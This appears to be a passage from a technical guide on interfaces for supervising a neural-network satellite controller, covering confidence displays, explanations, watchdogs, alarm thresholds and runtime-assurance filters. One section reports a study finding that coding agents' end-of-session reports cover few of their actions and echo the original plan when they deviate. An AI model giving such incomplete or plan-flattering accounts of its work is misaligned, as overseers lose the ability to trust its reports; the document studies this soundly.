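Flight records are least informative about manoeuvres the display marked as risky, because when an operator intervenes, the records can't show what the controller would have done. The team can rerun those manoeuvres in a simulator, but if the original estimate came from the same simulator, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the estimate was right.

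### Pilots in icing conditions

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether continually updated confidence information helps people who already know a system's average reliability. They built a neural-network decision aid to help pilots detect and handle ice building up on an aircraft in flight. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator cockpit on a moving platform. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw how confident the aid was in the current situation and how that confidence had recently changed.

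Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The fall in stalls is the strongest of these results because it shows that the pilots flew better, not only that they judged the aid better.

The comparison is relevant to satellite operators because the control group had the kind of information that a table of average success rates provides. But the pilots received advice and then flew the aircraft themselves, while an operator on the loop may never look at the display unless something draws her attention to it. The experiment also tested the current value and its history only together, so the trend may have contributed most of the benefit or none of it.

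### Robots that report their chances

Israelsen and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 255 people, recruited online, supervised a simulated delivery robot that had to avoid a pursuer. For each delivery, they saw a map and decided whether to authorise or cancel the trip. The penalty was large for approving a trip on which the robot was caught and small for cancelling a trip, much as in the threshold example. People who saw both the outcome and solver scores, translated into words, completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups, but their trust was only slightly higher.

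In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) gave 155 online participants a task closer to on-the-loop supervision. Each participant guided a simulated robot past craters to a goal and could switch between manual and automatic control or abort at any time. Before some tasks, a line of text gave a rating of the robot's confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers calculated this rating from 100 simulations for some participants and picked it at random for others. All participants also did tasks without a rating.

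Participants who saw calculated reports had fewer failures and more aborted missions than those who saw no report. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a failure is than an abort. A participant kept all 5 points for a success under automatic control, 2 after an abort and none after a failure, so aborting gave a higher expected score only if the chance of failure was above 60%. The statistical test treated 904 tasks as independent, although each person did several. It also left out the random reports, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the reports being accurate. Any message about confidence may make people more careful.

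The reports raised trust slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The robot's performance affected trust far more, as it should, changing it by about one standard deviation.

The label also depended on the length of the route, not only on the chance of success. It was based on a comparison of the robot's simulated gains and losses, in which each step subtracted one point, reaching the goal added 100, and falling into a crater subtracted 100. Suppose a 10-step route and a 50-step route each succeed 75% of the time, and failures come at the last step. The expected gains are about two and a half times the losses on the short route, but only equal to them on the long one. The robot would therefore report less confidence on the long route, although its chance of arriving was the same. An operator could not work out the chance of failure from the label.

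### Daphne and spacecraft faults

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an AI assistant called Daphne. Each participant completed two sessions. In one, Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words. In the other, it gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Each session had a balanced set of high- and low-uncertainty cases.

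High uncertainty significantly worsened people's results on every measure, including task performance, trust, reliance and confidence. The detailed version improved performance most in these cases, which suggests that the extra detail is most useful when the assistant's leading diagnosis is doubtful and people have to weigh alternatives.

The experiment does not show that numbers are better than words. The detailed version changed from words to numbers and added justifications at the same time, and either change could account for the improvement. A satellite team that replaced "likely" with "70%" and stopped there might see no benefit. (Explanations of a controller's reasons raise their own questions, which the next section covers.)

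### Numbers, words, ranges, trends and alerts

These experiments don't rank the formats, so a team has to choose one based largely on the decision the operator faces. Only numbers let her apply a threshold that changes between manoeuvres. She might accept a 10% risk on an inspection she can repeat on the next orbit but refuse a 1% risk near the target.

Words are quicker to read than numbers but less precise. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) cites research by Bartneck and Moltchanova, which found that phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly" match numerical probabilities systematically but imperfectly. A team can reduce this imprecision by defining its words and placing the boundaries between them where the operator's action should change. In the first example, "leave on" for less than a 5% chance of failure and "take over" above it would work better than five equal bands. The team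 would have to redefine the labels whenever the consequences of a failure or a takeover changed.

A range, such as 2–18%, also shows how well the team knows the probability. It is worth showing if the operator can postpone the manoeuvre or gather more information. If she can do neither, a wide range that crosses the threshold may only leave her unsure what to do, so the display should also give the best single estimate.

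Showing the trend gives the operator time to prepare before the estimate crosses the threshold, but small changes can be noise. With 100 simulations per estimate, the estimated chance of success could easily fall from 90% to 85% with no change in the real risk. The system should smooth out such changes or run more simulations, or operators will learn to ignore changes in the estimate.

An alert applies the threshold for the operator, which helps when she is supervising several things at once. But if the threshold is low, such as a 10% chance of failure, nine in ten of the manoeuvres the alert interrupts would have gone well. Given the consequences in the first example, she is still right to act each time, but she may stop responding, as operators often do when alarms are usually false. Operators need to know in advance how many alerts to expect for each failure prevented.

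The display could give one uncertainty figure for the whole inspection, one for each stage, or one for every command. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested a similar choice with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

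Showing uncertainty in finer detail did not make people more accurate. They answered 66% of questions correctly without any uncertainty information and 62–65% with it, differences that could be due to chance. Shading words to show uncertainty raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Showing a score for each reasoning step made people less likely to open the sources or search the web, perhaps because the detailed diagram of scores felt like a check in itself.

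A satellite operator could make the same mistake by studying a neat breakdown of confidence instead of the telemetry. The result needs some caution because the three levels of detail also used different calculations and graphics, and the model's confidence scores may have been too high to be useful. But a team still has good reason to start with one confidence figure per manoeuvre and add detail only if a trial shows that it improves decisions.

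### Objections to showing uncertainty

Showing uncertainty can give a busy operator more work. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) notes that uncertainty information can increase mental workload and slow people down, and that drivers in interviews were sharply divided about seeing it. Their preferences don't show whether it helps them drive. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots performed better with more information in a demanding task, so the extra attention can be worthwhile. A team can also limit the extra work by updating the display less often than the network's ten control cycles a second. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a robot that recalculates its confidence only when its measurements differ from the expected values. An operator's display could update in the same way.

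People also misread probabilities. An operator who sees "95% likely to succeed" may take it to mean "safe", although 95% is the point at which she should start to consider intervening. Tomsett and colleagues note that people tend to use "sure" and "confident" for gaps in knowledge and "chance" for random events, so the word "confidence" on a display may suggest the wrong kind of uncertainty. The remedy is to display the chance of failure next to the threshold, perhaps as a count, such as "about 1 in 20 manoeuvres like this one fail; take over at 1 in 20 or more". Operators would then only have to compare two figures, because the people who set the threshold would have done the harder thinking beforehand, when they had time for it.

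Overconfident estimates are a more serious problem, because an operator can't see the error and a better layout makes the wrong number more persuasive. Israelsen and colleagues compare the risk to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. A system that assesses itself with its own model of the task will repeat that model's mistakes. As safeguards, the researchers suggest external standards and scores that compare predictions with real outcomes. A team should add a rule for when to show no figure, such as when too few comparable tests exist or when a separate monitor finds the conditions unfamiliar. An operator who sees "No estimate" would at least go back to the test results and her scripted commands, whereas a confident 2% would give her no reason to act.

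## Explain what the system is doing and why

To decide how to respond to a displayed chance of failure, an operator needs to know what the satellite is doing, why, and what will probably happen next. An interface is transparent to the extent that it gives her this information. When a neural network is in control, the reasons are the hardest part to provide, because producing a plausible explanation of a command is much easier than showing that the explanation describes what the network computed.

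### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model that several later experiments use. They adapted it from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around her, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. Their model lists what an interface should tell the operator about the system:

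- level 1: its current state, goals and proposed actions
- level 2: the reasoning behind those actions, and the constraints it takes into account
- level 3: what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty

Suppose the inspection satellite is moving around its target to photograph a panel before the panel goes dark. A display with all three levels might look like this (the numbers are invented):

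| Level | What the operator sees | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task: inspect panel 7. Now 120 metres from the target and approaching at 0.10 metres a second | The assigned task and telemetry |
| 2 | Panel 7 stays sunlit for another 18 minutes. The filter cut the requested speed from 0.16 to 0.10 metres a second because of the speed limit | Orbit calculations and the filter's log |
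| 3 | Reaches its viewing position, 60 metres from the target, in 10 minutes. Chance of failure: 4% | Simulations of the network from the satellite's present state |

The two lines at level 2 are different kinds of explanation. The runtime assurance filter compares each command with written limits, so its log records the actual reason for the change in speed. The remaining sunlight is a good reason to go to panel 7 now, but nobody has shown that it affected the network's output.

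This difficulty comes partly from the model's origins. Chen and her co-authors drew on a theory of software agents that store their beliefs, desires and intentions separately and can therefore report them. The satellite's network stores none of these in a readable form. It turns the current state into a command ten times a second, so even its plan for the next ten minutes has to come from a simulation.

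An operator does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone with little time may need only the proposed action and its expected result. When the spacecraft is close to its target, that could mean the predicted path and its smallest distance from the target. The National Academies similarly note that explanations can directly affect a decision when people have enough time to process them.

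Knowing how a system reaches its decisions can still reveal problems that its record doesn't show. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes an example from a separate model by Lyons, in which a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this has a reason to doubt the robot if the ground sensors are compromised, even if it has been right every time so far. Lyons also recommends showing who is responsible for each task. The inspection satellite's display should therefore show whether the network or a script is in control.

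Chen and her co-authors don't expect trust to always rise with transparency, since information showing that a system is unreliable should lower trust. They also list an error that studies of trust often leave out, in which the operator correctly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one.

In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah use the same theory to work out what explanations of AI systems in general should cover.

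### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a preferred plan and an alternative. The agent's recommendation was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays.

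| Display | Correct recommendations that participants accepted |
|---|---|
| The plan alone | about 76% |
| The plan and the agent's reasons | 87% |
| The plan, the reasons and uncertainty | 89% |

Bhaskara reports these figures and notes that the last two did not differ significantly. Participants also rejected more of the wrong recommendations as transparency increased, and information about uncertainty seems to have helped more with these than with correct recommendations. Neither workload nor response time increased.

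This result supports transparency, but the task was well suited to it. The reasons on the display were the factors the agent had weighed, such as speed and sensor coverage, and participants received messages containing information the agent had missed, so they could compare the two and see what it had left out. A neural network doesn't come with a list of the factors it has weighed, and its errors may have causes other than missing information.

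Other experiments had more mixed results. Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including this one, and found that giving people the agent's reasons generally improved their performance. Adding information beyond the reasons sometimes helped, sometimes had no effect and sometimes did harm.

In one of these studies, Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy through a simulated city while software recommended changes of route. One version of the software gave only the recommendation, a second added a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third also gave the time of the report. Participants made correct decisions marginally more often with the reason than without it. Adding the time did not improve their decisions, and Bhaskara lists this study among those in which extra information worsened performance. The researchers thought the time made the situation ambiguous. An hour-old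 report of fog may no longer be true, and participants could not check.

Operators should still see how old their data is, but a display that raises a doubt should also give them a way to resolve it, such as a button that requests a new image.

Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness while participants monitored a simulated robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. Awareness improved when the display showed the robot's reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty. The effects on trust were also inconsistent. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display showed uncertainty, while in Selkowitz's, showing the robot's reasons raised trust and showing uncertainty did not.

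These studies cannot show which level of information produced the results. Each display added information to the previous one, so level 3 never appeared without level 2, and the amount to read grew with each level. The content of the levels also differed between experiments. The most detailed display in Mercado's experiment added information about uncertainty, while the one in the convoy experiment added the time of a report.

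A later review by van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, is more favourable. Across 17 experiments, they found promising effects on awareness and performance without an increase in workload. The most consistent lesson for a satellite team is that showing operators the system's reasons is worth testing first. The evidence for adding all the other information to the same screen is weaker.

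### What can be explained about a neural network

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* distinguishes explanations of how confident a system is, of which observations influenced its decision, and of why it chose one action over another (contrastive explanations). Engineers can produce versions of all three for a learned controller, but some describe what the network does much more accurately than others.

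The ground computer can run the actual network in a simulator and draw the satellite's predicted path. The path accurately shows the network's behaviour as long as the simulator is accurate. It doesn't show why the network steers that way, but an operator who sees the path pass behind the target, where the camera has no view of panel 7, knows enough to object.

**Alternative actions.** The simulator can also force a different first command, such as waiting for a minute, and then let the network continue. Comparing the results might show that waiting saves 5% of the fuel but misses the light. This tells the operator what would have happened, not whether the network considered it. (The STARS interface also offers a choice among several plans, which the section on redirecting the system covers.)

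**Critical states.** In 2018, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues proposed showing people the situations in which a learned controller treats the choice of action as especially important. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the controller can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. One way to measure how critical a state is compares the best action with the average one:

gap(s) = max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)

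Suppose that, far from the target, thrusting left has a value of 80, coasting 79 and thrusting right 78. The gap between the best value and the average is 1, so the choice barely matters. Close to the target, braking has a value of 80, coasting 10 and accelerating −90. The average is 0, so the gap is 80. An engineer could show the operator the 20 states with the largest gaps and what the network does in each.

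*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* reports that seeing a controller's critical states helped people decide whether to use it and when to take over from it. If the list includes no state with the Sun near the camera, the network may not have learned that pointing at the Sun is dangerous. But an operator will notice the omission only if she already knows that such states should be there. The values are also estimates, and if they come from a separately trained network, they can be wrong for states that were rare in its training data.

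Feature attribution scores how much each of the network's inputs influences a command. A simple method changes one input slightly and measures how much the command changes, but this can miss the most important input. Suppose the network brakes harder as the satellite gets closer to the target, and reaches full braking at 50 metres. At 40 metres, changing the distance input by one metre doesn't change the command, because braking is already at its limit. The method gives distance a score of zero, even though distance is why the satellite is braking.

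Another method replaces the input with a reference value. If the reference is 200 metres, where the satellite wouldn't brake at all, the method attributes the braking entirely to distance. If it is 45 metres, the method attributes none of the braking to distance. Both results are correct about the network, but they use different reference values, so a display that shows "distance: high influence" should also show the reference value.

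Engineers can try to explain the network by **fitting a simpler model afterwards**. They record thousands of the network's decisions and fit a short set of rules that reproduces most of them. Operators can read the rules, but the network still controls the satellite. Suppose the rules match the network in 99% of ordinary states and 40% of states near a safety limit, and that one state in 20 is near a limit. The rules then match the network about 96% of the time overall, but they are wrong in 60% of the states near a limit, where the operator most needs them. The team should measure the match separately for each operating condition, as it does for the controller's success rate.

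### Does the explanation describe the network?

If an explanation predicts how the network would respond to a change, engineers can test it by making that change. For example, if the explanation is that the satellite turned away because the Sun was too close to its sensor, they can rerun the same moment in the simulator with the Sun somewhere else. If the network still turns the satellite away, the explanation is wrong.

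The test requires care because the inputs are connected. Moving the Sun should also change the lighting on the target and the power from the solar panels. If engineers change only the Sun's direction, they may give the network a combination of inputs that never occurs in orbit and learn little about its normal behaviour. They should change related inputs together and repeat the test from many starting states.

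Another check replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network learned, so an explanation based on that learning should change a great deal. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this check to methods that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. Some widely used methods produced much the same highlights for the random network. The highlights mostly followed the edges of objects, so they looked reasonable to people but could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

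These tests show whether an explanation is faithful to the network, but a faithful explanation can still be useless to operators, as a complete list of the network's 65,000 weights would be. A team also needs to check whether operators can use the explanation to predict what the controller will do in a situation they haven't seen.

### Comparing kinds of explanation with people

People's opinion of an explanation is easier to measure than its usefulness. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants read a short scenario and answered a multiple-choice question with help from a virtual agent's explanation. Explainability correlated with performance, and it correlated strongly with trust and with the agent's perceived social competence. The study tested different kinds of explanation, so the results are broader than those from a single display. But participants saw the correct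 answer and their running score after every question and filled in the trust questionnaire only at the end, so some may have trusted the agent because they had scored well rather than because its explanations were clear.

A newer study offers the most direct comparison for space operations. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*, published online in *Human Factors* in June, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) used a dynamic simulator of a spaceflight task to evaluate explanation types on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Having all five measures from one task is helpful because an explanation could do well on one and badly on another. For example, a team that asked operators only which explanation they preferred might choose one that made them slower.

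Supervising a satellite is also more like a dynamic task than a written question, because the situation keeps changing while the operator reads. The Daphne study, which found that detailed explanations helped most with uncertain diagnoses, was about examining faults after they appear.

Experience may affect which explanations people want. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found that heat-map explanations reduced controllers' mental workload. Less experienced controllers reported a greater effect and were more willing to adopt the system, while some experienced ones preferred a version without explanations. The researchers suggest that experienced controllers may be reluctant to engage with a tool that disrupts their routines. Some may also have been able to judge the advice by looking at the traffic, in which case the heat map only gave them more to look at. A satellite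 team can accommodate both groups by letting operators open the explanation when they want it.

### When explanations make wrong advice persuasive

The main objection to explanations is that they may make people more willing to accept a system's advice even when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with people who used an AI system to help them judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether or not it was correct, and did not make the person and the system together more accurate than they were without explanations.

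A rise in correct decisions can hide this effect. Suppose a controller proposes 100 manoeuvres, 90 good and 10 bad, and the operator approves or rejects each one. The acceptance rates are invented, and the costs are those of the earlier example, in which each intervention costs 1 and each failure 20:

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good manoeuvres accepted | 80% | 90% |
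| Bad manoeuvres accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 85 |
| Total cost | 104 | 133 |

With explanations, the operator accepts more manoeuvres, and because most manoeuvres are good, she makes seven more correct decisions overall. She avoids nine unnecessary interventions but lets through two more failures, which do more harm than those interventions would have. The explanations would look successful in a study that reported only her accuracy.

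An operator on the loop, who doesn't have to approve the system's actions, may stop monitoring it if its explanations are reassuring. The scores for each reasoning step in the experiment on medical questions seem to have had a similar effect.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI system's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Earlier studies may have found no such reduction because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone.

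This reply fits the results from unmanned vehicles, where people could compare the agent's reasons with messages they had already read. It also lets designers choose between explanations by how easily an operator can check them. An operator can see at a glance whether a predicted path crosses the boundary around the target, but she would have to rerun the network to check a claim that the target's rotation had an influence of 0.43 on the last command. The path is therefore the better candidate for a live display, while engineers can use influence scores to investigate a failure afterwards.

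The reply does not cover errors that leave the explanation looking normal. If the simulator has the wrong rotation rate for the target, the screen will show the predicted path safely outside the boundary while the real satellite heads for a solar panel. As with confidence displays, an operator trial should include some of these failures.

### Reports that an AI system writes about itself

Language models can explain almost anything fluently, so a team might use one to summarize each satellite pass. Software developers already rely on similar summaries. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a developer, usually finishes by describing what it did.

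*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these descriptions with logs that the surrounding software recorded. The September study covers 355,942 actions in 5,851 sessions by real developers. The agents' final reports referred to about 9% of the actions. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of actions the agent had taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

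A report can cover a small percentage of an agent's actions without being misleading. Suppose an agent reads 30 files, edits two and runs the tests eight times, then reports that it changed two files and ran the tests. The researchers matched each statement to at most one action, so this report would cover three of the 40 actions, or about 8%. Most developers would be happy with it, but they would be less happy if the agent had also deleted a folder and given the same report. About 0.3% of the actions in the study matched patterns for commands that are hard to reverse, such as recursive deletion.

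Two other results are more worrying than the 9%. Reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a developer could not treat an incomplete report as a warning. And the further the agent departed from its original plan, the more its reports resembled the plan rather than its actions, so they were least dependable when something unplanned had happened. Reports in general did not show this bias toward the plan.

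The researchers reported that their automated check of the agents' claims failed, and they drew no conclusion about how often the claims were false. They had used a language model to check whether the log supported each claim. In a sample of 99 claims, the model classified 66 as supported, while the researchers found support for 36. The model also did some of the matching used to calculate the 9% figure, so that figure is approximate. All the sessions involved software rather than vehicles or spacecraft.

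Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that researchers studying trust in automation have normally assumed that a designer decides what the operator sees. That assumption fails when the system writes its own summary. For the inspection satellite, a fixed program should produce the core of the report from the logs. This core could list every change the filter made, the largest gap between desired and actual commands, the fuel used and any limit the satellite approached. If a language model turns the list into sentences, the operator should be able to open the log entry behind each one.

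### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives for explanations in its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The paper separates explanations for engineers and accident investigators from operational explainability, the information people need while using the system. This division is sensible for learned controllers because an investigator has time to use influence scores and reruns, which would only distract an operator.

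For operational use, EASA asks designers to work out which outputs need explaining and to present those explanations clearly. The level of detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and the timing should suit the urgency of the decision. Users should be able to ask for more detail. The designer should ensure that the explanation is valid, and the system should indicate how reliable its output is.

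EASA wrote this guidance for aviation, so it doesn't bind satellite operators, but it is still a useful checklist. In late 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications. Validity is the hardest request to meet with a neural network, and a team could support its case with the reruns and random-weight checks described above. The request about timing may rule out most explanations close to the target, where the operator might have time to read only the predicted path, the smallest distance along it and the chance of failure.

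## Warn the operator when the system nears its limits

Even with a confidence display and good explanations, an operator can miss the moment when a controller leaves the conditions it was built for, because she may not be looking at the screen or thinking about the right danger. A warning can draw her attention, and an automatic safeguard can act before she does. A 1990s study of airline pilots showed that experts need this help too.

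### Experienced pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested a computer aid for changing an aircraft's route in flight. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each used one of three versions:

- sketching: the pilot drew a route, and the computer worked out its fuel use, timing and best altitudes
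- on request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them
- automatic: the computer also proposed a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one

All the pilots worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes a later run of the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. The figures below are for the pilots.

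The aid was brittle because it treated weather forecasts as fact. In the third case, scattered thunderstorms lay across the path of a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and the automatic version proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown together. A route further west was better. One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, as did three of ten in the on-request group and four of ten in the automatic group. With groups this small, a gap as large as one pilot versus four would occur about 30% of the time even if the version made no difference.

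The first case gives stronger evidence that the computer's proposals changed how pilots thought. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 accepted one that passed close to a storm. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, two chose that route and six gave the storm more room. Both choices were reasonable, but the pilots reached them differently. Those who drew the route leg by leg had to zoom in where it turned towards the destination, so they saw how near the storm was and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a national map and saw nothing wrong with it.

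Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' flying experience and their performance. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out detailed alternatives, so those who chose the eastern route the computer proposed had not all accepted it blindly. But several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence near the end of the flight, then returned to the computer's proposal without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. He evidently knew enough to choose well, but nothing in the task made him apply that knowledge to the computer's proposal.

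Designers usually deal with brittleness by keeping a person in the loop, which Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call the typical "safety valve". The pilots' results show that this safeguard can fail, but also that removing the computer's advice isn't a good solution. One sketching pilot built the poor eastern route himself, and another flew around the whole storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots turned into headwinds, partly because some never looked at the wind map.

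Layton and colleagues suggest showing the best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot has to compare them. They also suggest an alert when a proposed route passes too close to a developing problem. An operator on the loop needs such an alert more than these pilots did, because the satellite's network acts without requiring her to choose.

### How a watchdog works

A watchdog for a neural network can use the activity in the network's hidden layers. In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues describe one called BetterNet. It works in four steps:

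1. Engineers run the controller through many simulations. They record the activity in its hidden layers and how well it performed.
2. They fit a statistical model that predicts performance from the activity.
3. In flight, the model takes in the network's current activity and outputs a predicted chance of success.
4. A separate score measures how far the current situation lies from the data used to fit the model.

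The last step is out-of-distribution detection. A simple version would check whether each reading falls within its usual range, but this misses unusual combinations. Suppose that the sunlight on a satellite's panels and the power they produce nearly always rise and fall together. Let x and y be the two readings, measured in standard deviations from their averages in the training data, and let ρ be the correlation between them. A standard measure of distance from the training data is:

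distance = √[(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)]

Suppose sunlight and power have a correlation of 0.9. When both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is 1.5, which is unremarkable. When sunlight is 1.5 standard deviations above average and power is 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7. Neither reading is strange by itself, but the combination suggests a damaged panel.

Another method compares a new case with its nearest neighbours in the training data. The skin-lesion system in Ventura and colleagues' experiment does this at successive layers of a neural network. The more consistently the network processes the new image like similar training images, the higher the reliability score. In one example, the system rated a lesion 98 out of 100 for melanoma but gave the case a reliability score of only 11. Without the reliability score, a user would have had no reason to doubt the melanoma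 rating.

An operator needs both outputs of a watchdog, because a controller can fail in familiar conditions and succeed in unfamiliar ones:

| Predicted success | Conditions | What the operator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| High | Familiar | The controller will probably do well |
| Low | Familiar | The controller will probably miss a requirement, so she should check whether her scripted commands would do better |
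| High | Unfamiliar | The prediction is unreliable and gives her no reason to leave the controller on |
| Low | Unfamiliar | The prediction is unreliable, but she has no good evidence for the controller either |

A watchdog that monitors only the network's activity has the same blind spots as the network. If a fuel valve starts to leak and none of the network's inputs measures fuel, the leak won't change the network's activity until it affects the satellite's motion. The team still needs ordinary alarms for valves, batteries and sensors.

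### One warning in orbit

The watchdog that Hobbs and colleagues fitted to simulations of the spacecraft predicted the chance that the satellite would both point within 30 degrees of its assigned direction and stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun. On the Sun-avoidance flight described earlier, this forecast began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite missed the 30-degree pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

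Giving up pointing to protect the sensor was correct, and for some positions of the Sun no controller could meet both requirements. The pointing requirement lets the sensor turn up to 30 degrees away from its assigned direction, which adds at most 30 degrees to its angle from the Sun. If the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the assigned direction, the sensor can't reach the required 45 degrees within that limit.

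An operator who took over because the prediction was falling might therefore have gained nothing. If her script had put pointing first, she could even have exposed the sensor to the Sun. The alert would be more useful if it distinguished a failing controller from a conflict between requirements. The ground software could do this by also predicting how well the scripted commands would perform.

Engineers can work out the Sun's position relative to a satellite well in advance, so a simple geometric calculation might have given the same warning of the conflict before the test began. The watchdog would be more valuable if it predicted failures that this calculation cannot, such as a network turning the satellite the wrong way.

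The operator would also have had less than the full 350 seconds to respond. The start of the decline is visible on the finished graph, but a live alarm sounds only when the prediction falls below a threshold. Setting the threshold low enough to avoid alarms for small dips delays the warning further. If the satellite is out of contact with the ground, the operator may not receive the warning in time, so an onboard safeguard would have to respond.

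The watchdog scored the scenario as familiar, so the result provides little evidence about whether it would warn of an unfamiliar failure. One scenario also can't establish a false-alarm rate. And because the safeguards ran in shadow mode, the flight didn't test whether an operator would notice a warning and respond well.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Anyone who sets an alarm's threshold has to trade missed failures against false alarms. Suppose a controller performs 1,000 manoeuvres, ten of which will fail unless the operator intervenes. As in the earlier examples, each intervention costs 1 and each failure costs 20. A team can choose between a sensitive alarm and a strict one (all the numbers are invented):

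| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that trigger the alarm | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 6 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 18% | 50% |
| Total cost if the operator responds to every alarm | 69 | 92 |
| Total cost if she responds to half the sensitive alarms or 90% of the strict ones | 135 | 103 |

The sensitive alarm is better if the operator always responds. But people respond less to an alarm that is usually false, as Parasuraman and Riley observed. In the last row, the sensitive alarm is worse because the operator ignores half of its real warnings as well as half of its false ones. Testing only the alarm would miss this, so a team also needs to measure how often operators respond after using it for a few weeks.

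The result depends on the response rates, which will differ between teams. If operators also responded to 90% of the sensitive alarms, the sensitive alarm would still be better. A team can show the reason for each alarm so that the operator can quickly dismiss false ones. It can also require the prediction to stay below the threshold for, say, 30 seconds, which prevents alarms from brief dips but leaves the operator 30 seconds less to act. Avoiding false alarms also helps build trust. Test pilots of the F-16 collision-avoidance system cited its lack of nuisance activations as one reason they trusted it.

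Missed alarms are harder for an operator to learn from because she may never find out about them. She may also take silence to mean that nothing is wrong. With the strict alarm, four of the 988 manoeuvres without an alarm would still fail. The chance of failure is therefore 0.4% when the alarm is silent, compared with 1% overall, which is useful to know, but she should still check. Silence can also mean that the watchdog has crashed, so the display should show when it last ran.

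### Switching to a backup or making the smallest change

A warning is of little use if the operator has no time to act on it. Runtime assurance can act without the operator, either by replacing the controller's command with one from a backup or by changing the command as little as possible.

A switching system predicts the path that the satellite would follow under the controller's command. If the path stays within the safety limits, the system passes the command on, and otherwise it uses the backup. If u_des is the command that the network requests, u_b the backup's command and u_act the one that the satellite carries out, the rule is:

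- u_act = u_des if the predicted path stays safe
- u_act = u_b otherwise

A smallest-change filter instead looks at all the commands that would keep the satellite safe and picks the one closest to the network's request. Let h be the margin to a safety limit, which is positive while the satellite is safe. The filter solves this problem in every control cycle:

choose u to minimise (u − u_des)², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −αh

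The constraint allows the margin to shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. The number α sets how fast the margin may shrink. With several limits, the filter must satisfy one such constraint for each. Engineers call h a control barrier function.

Suppose the satellite must stay at least 50 metres from its target, and the command u is simply its approach speed. At distance d, the margin is d − 50, and it shrinks at the rate u. The constraint becomes:

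u ≤ α(d − 50)

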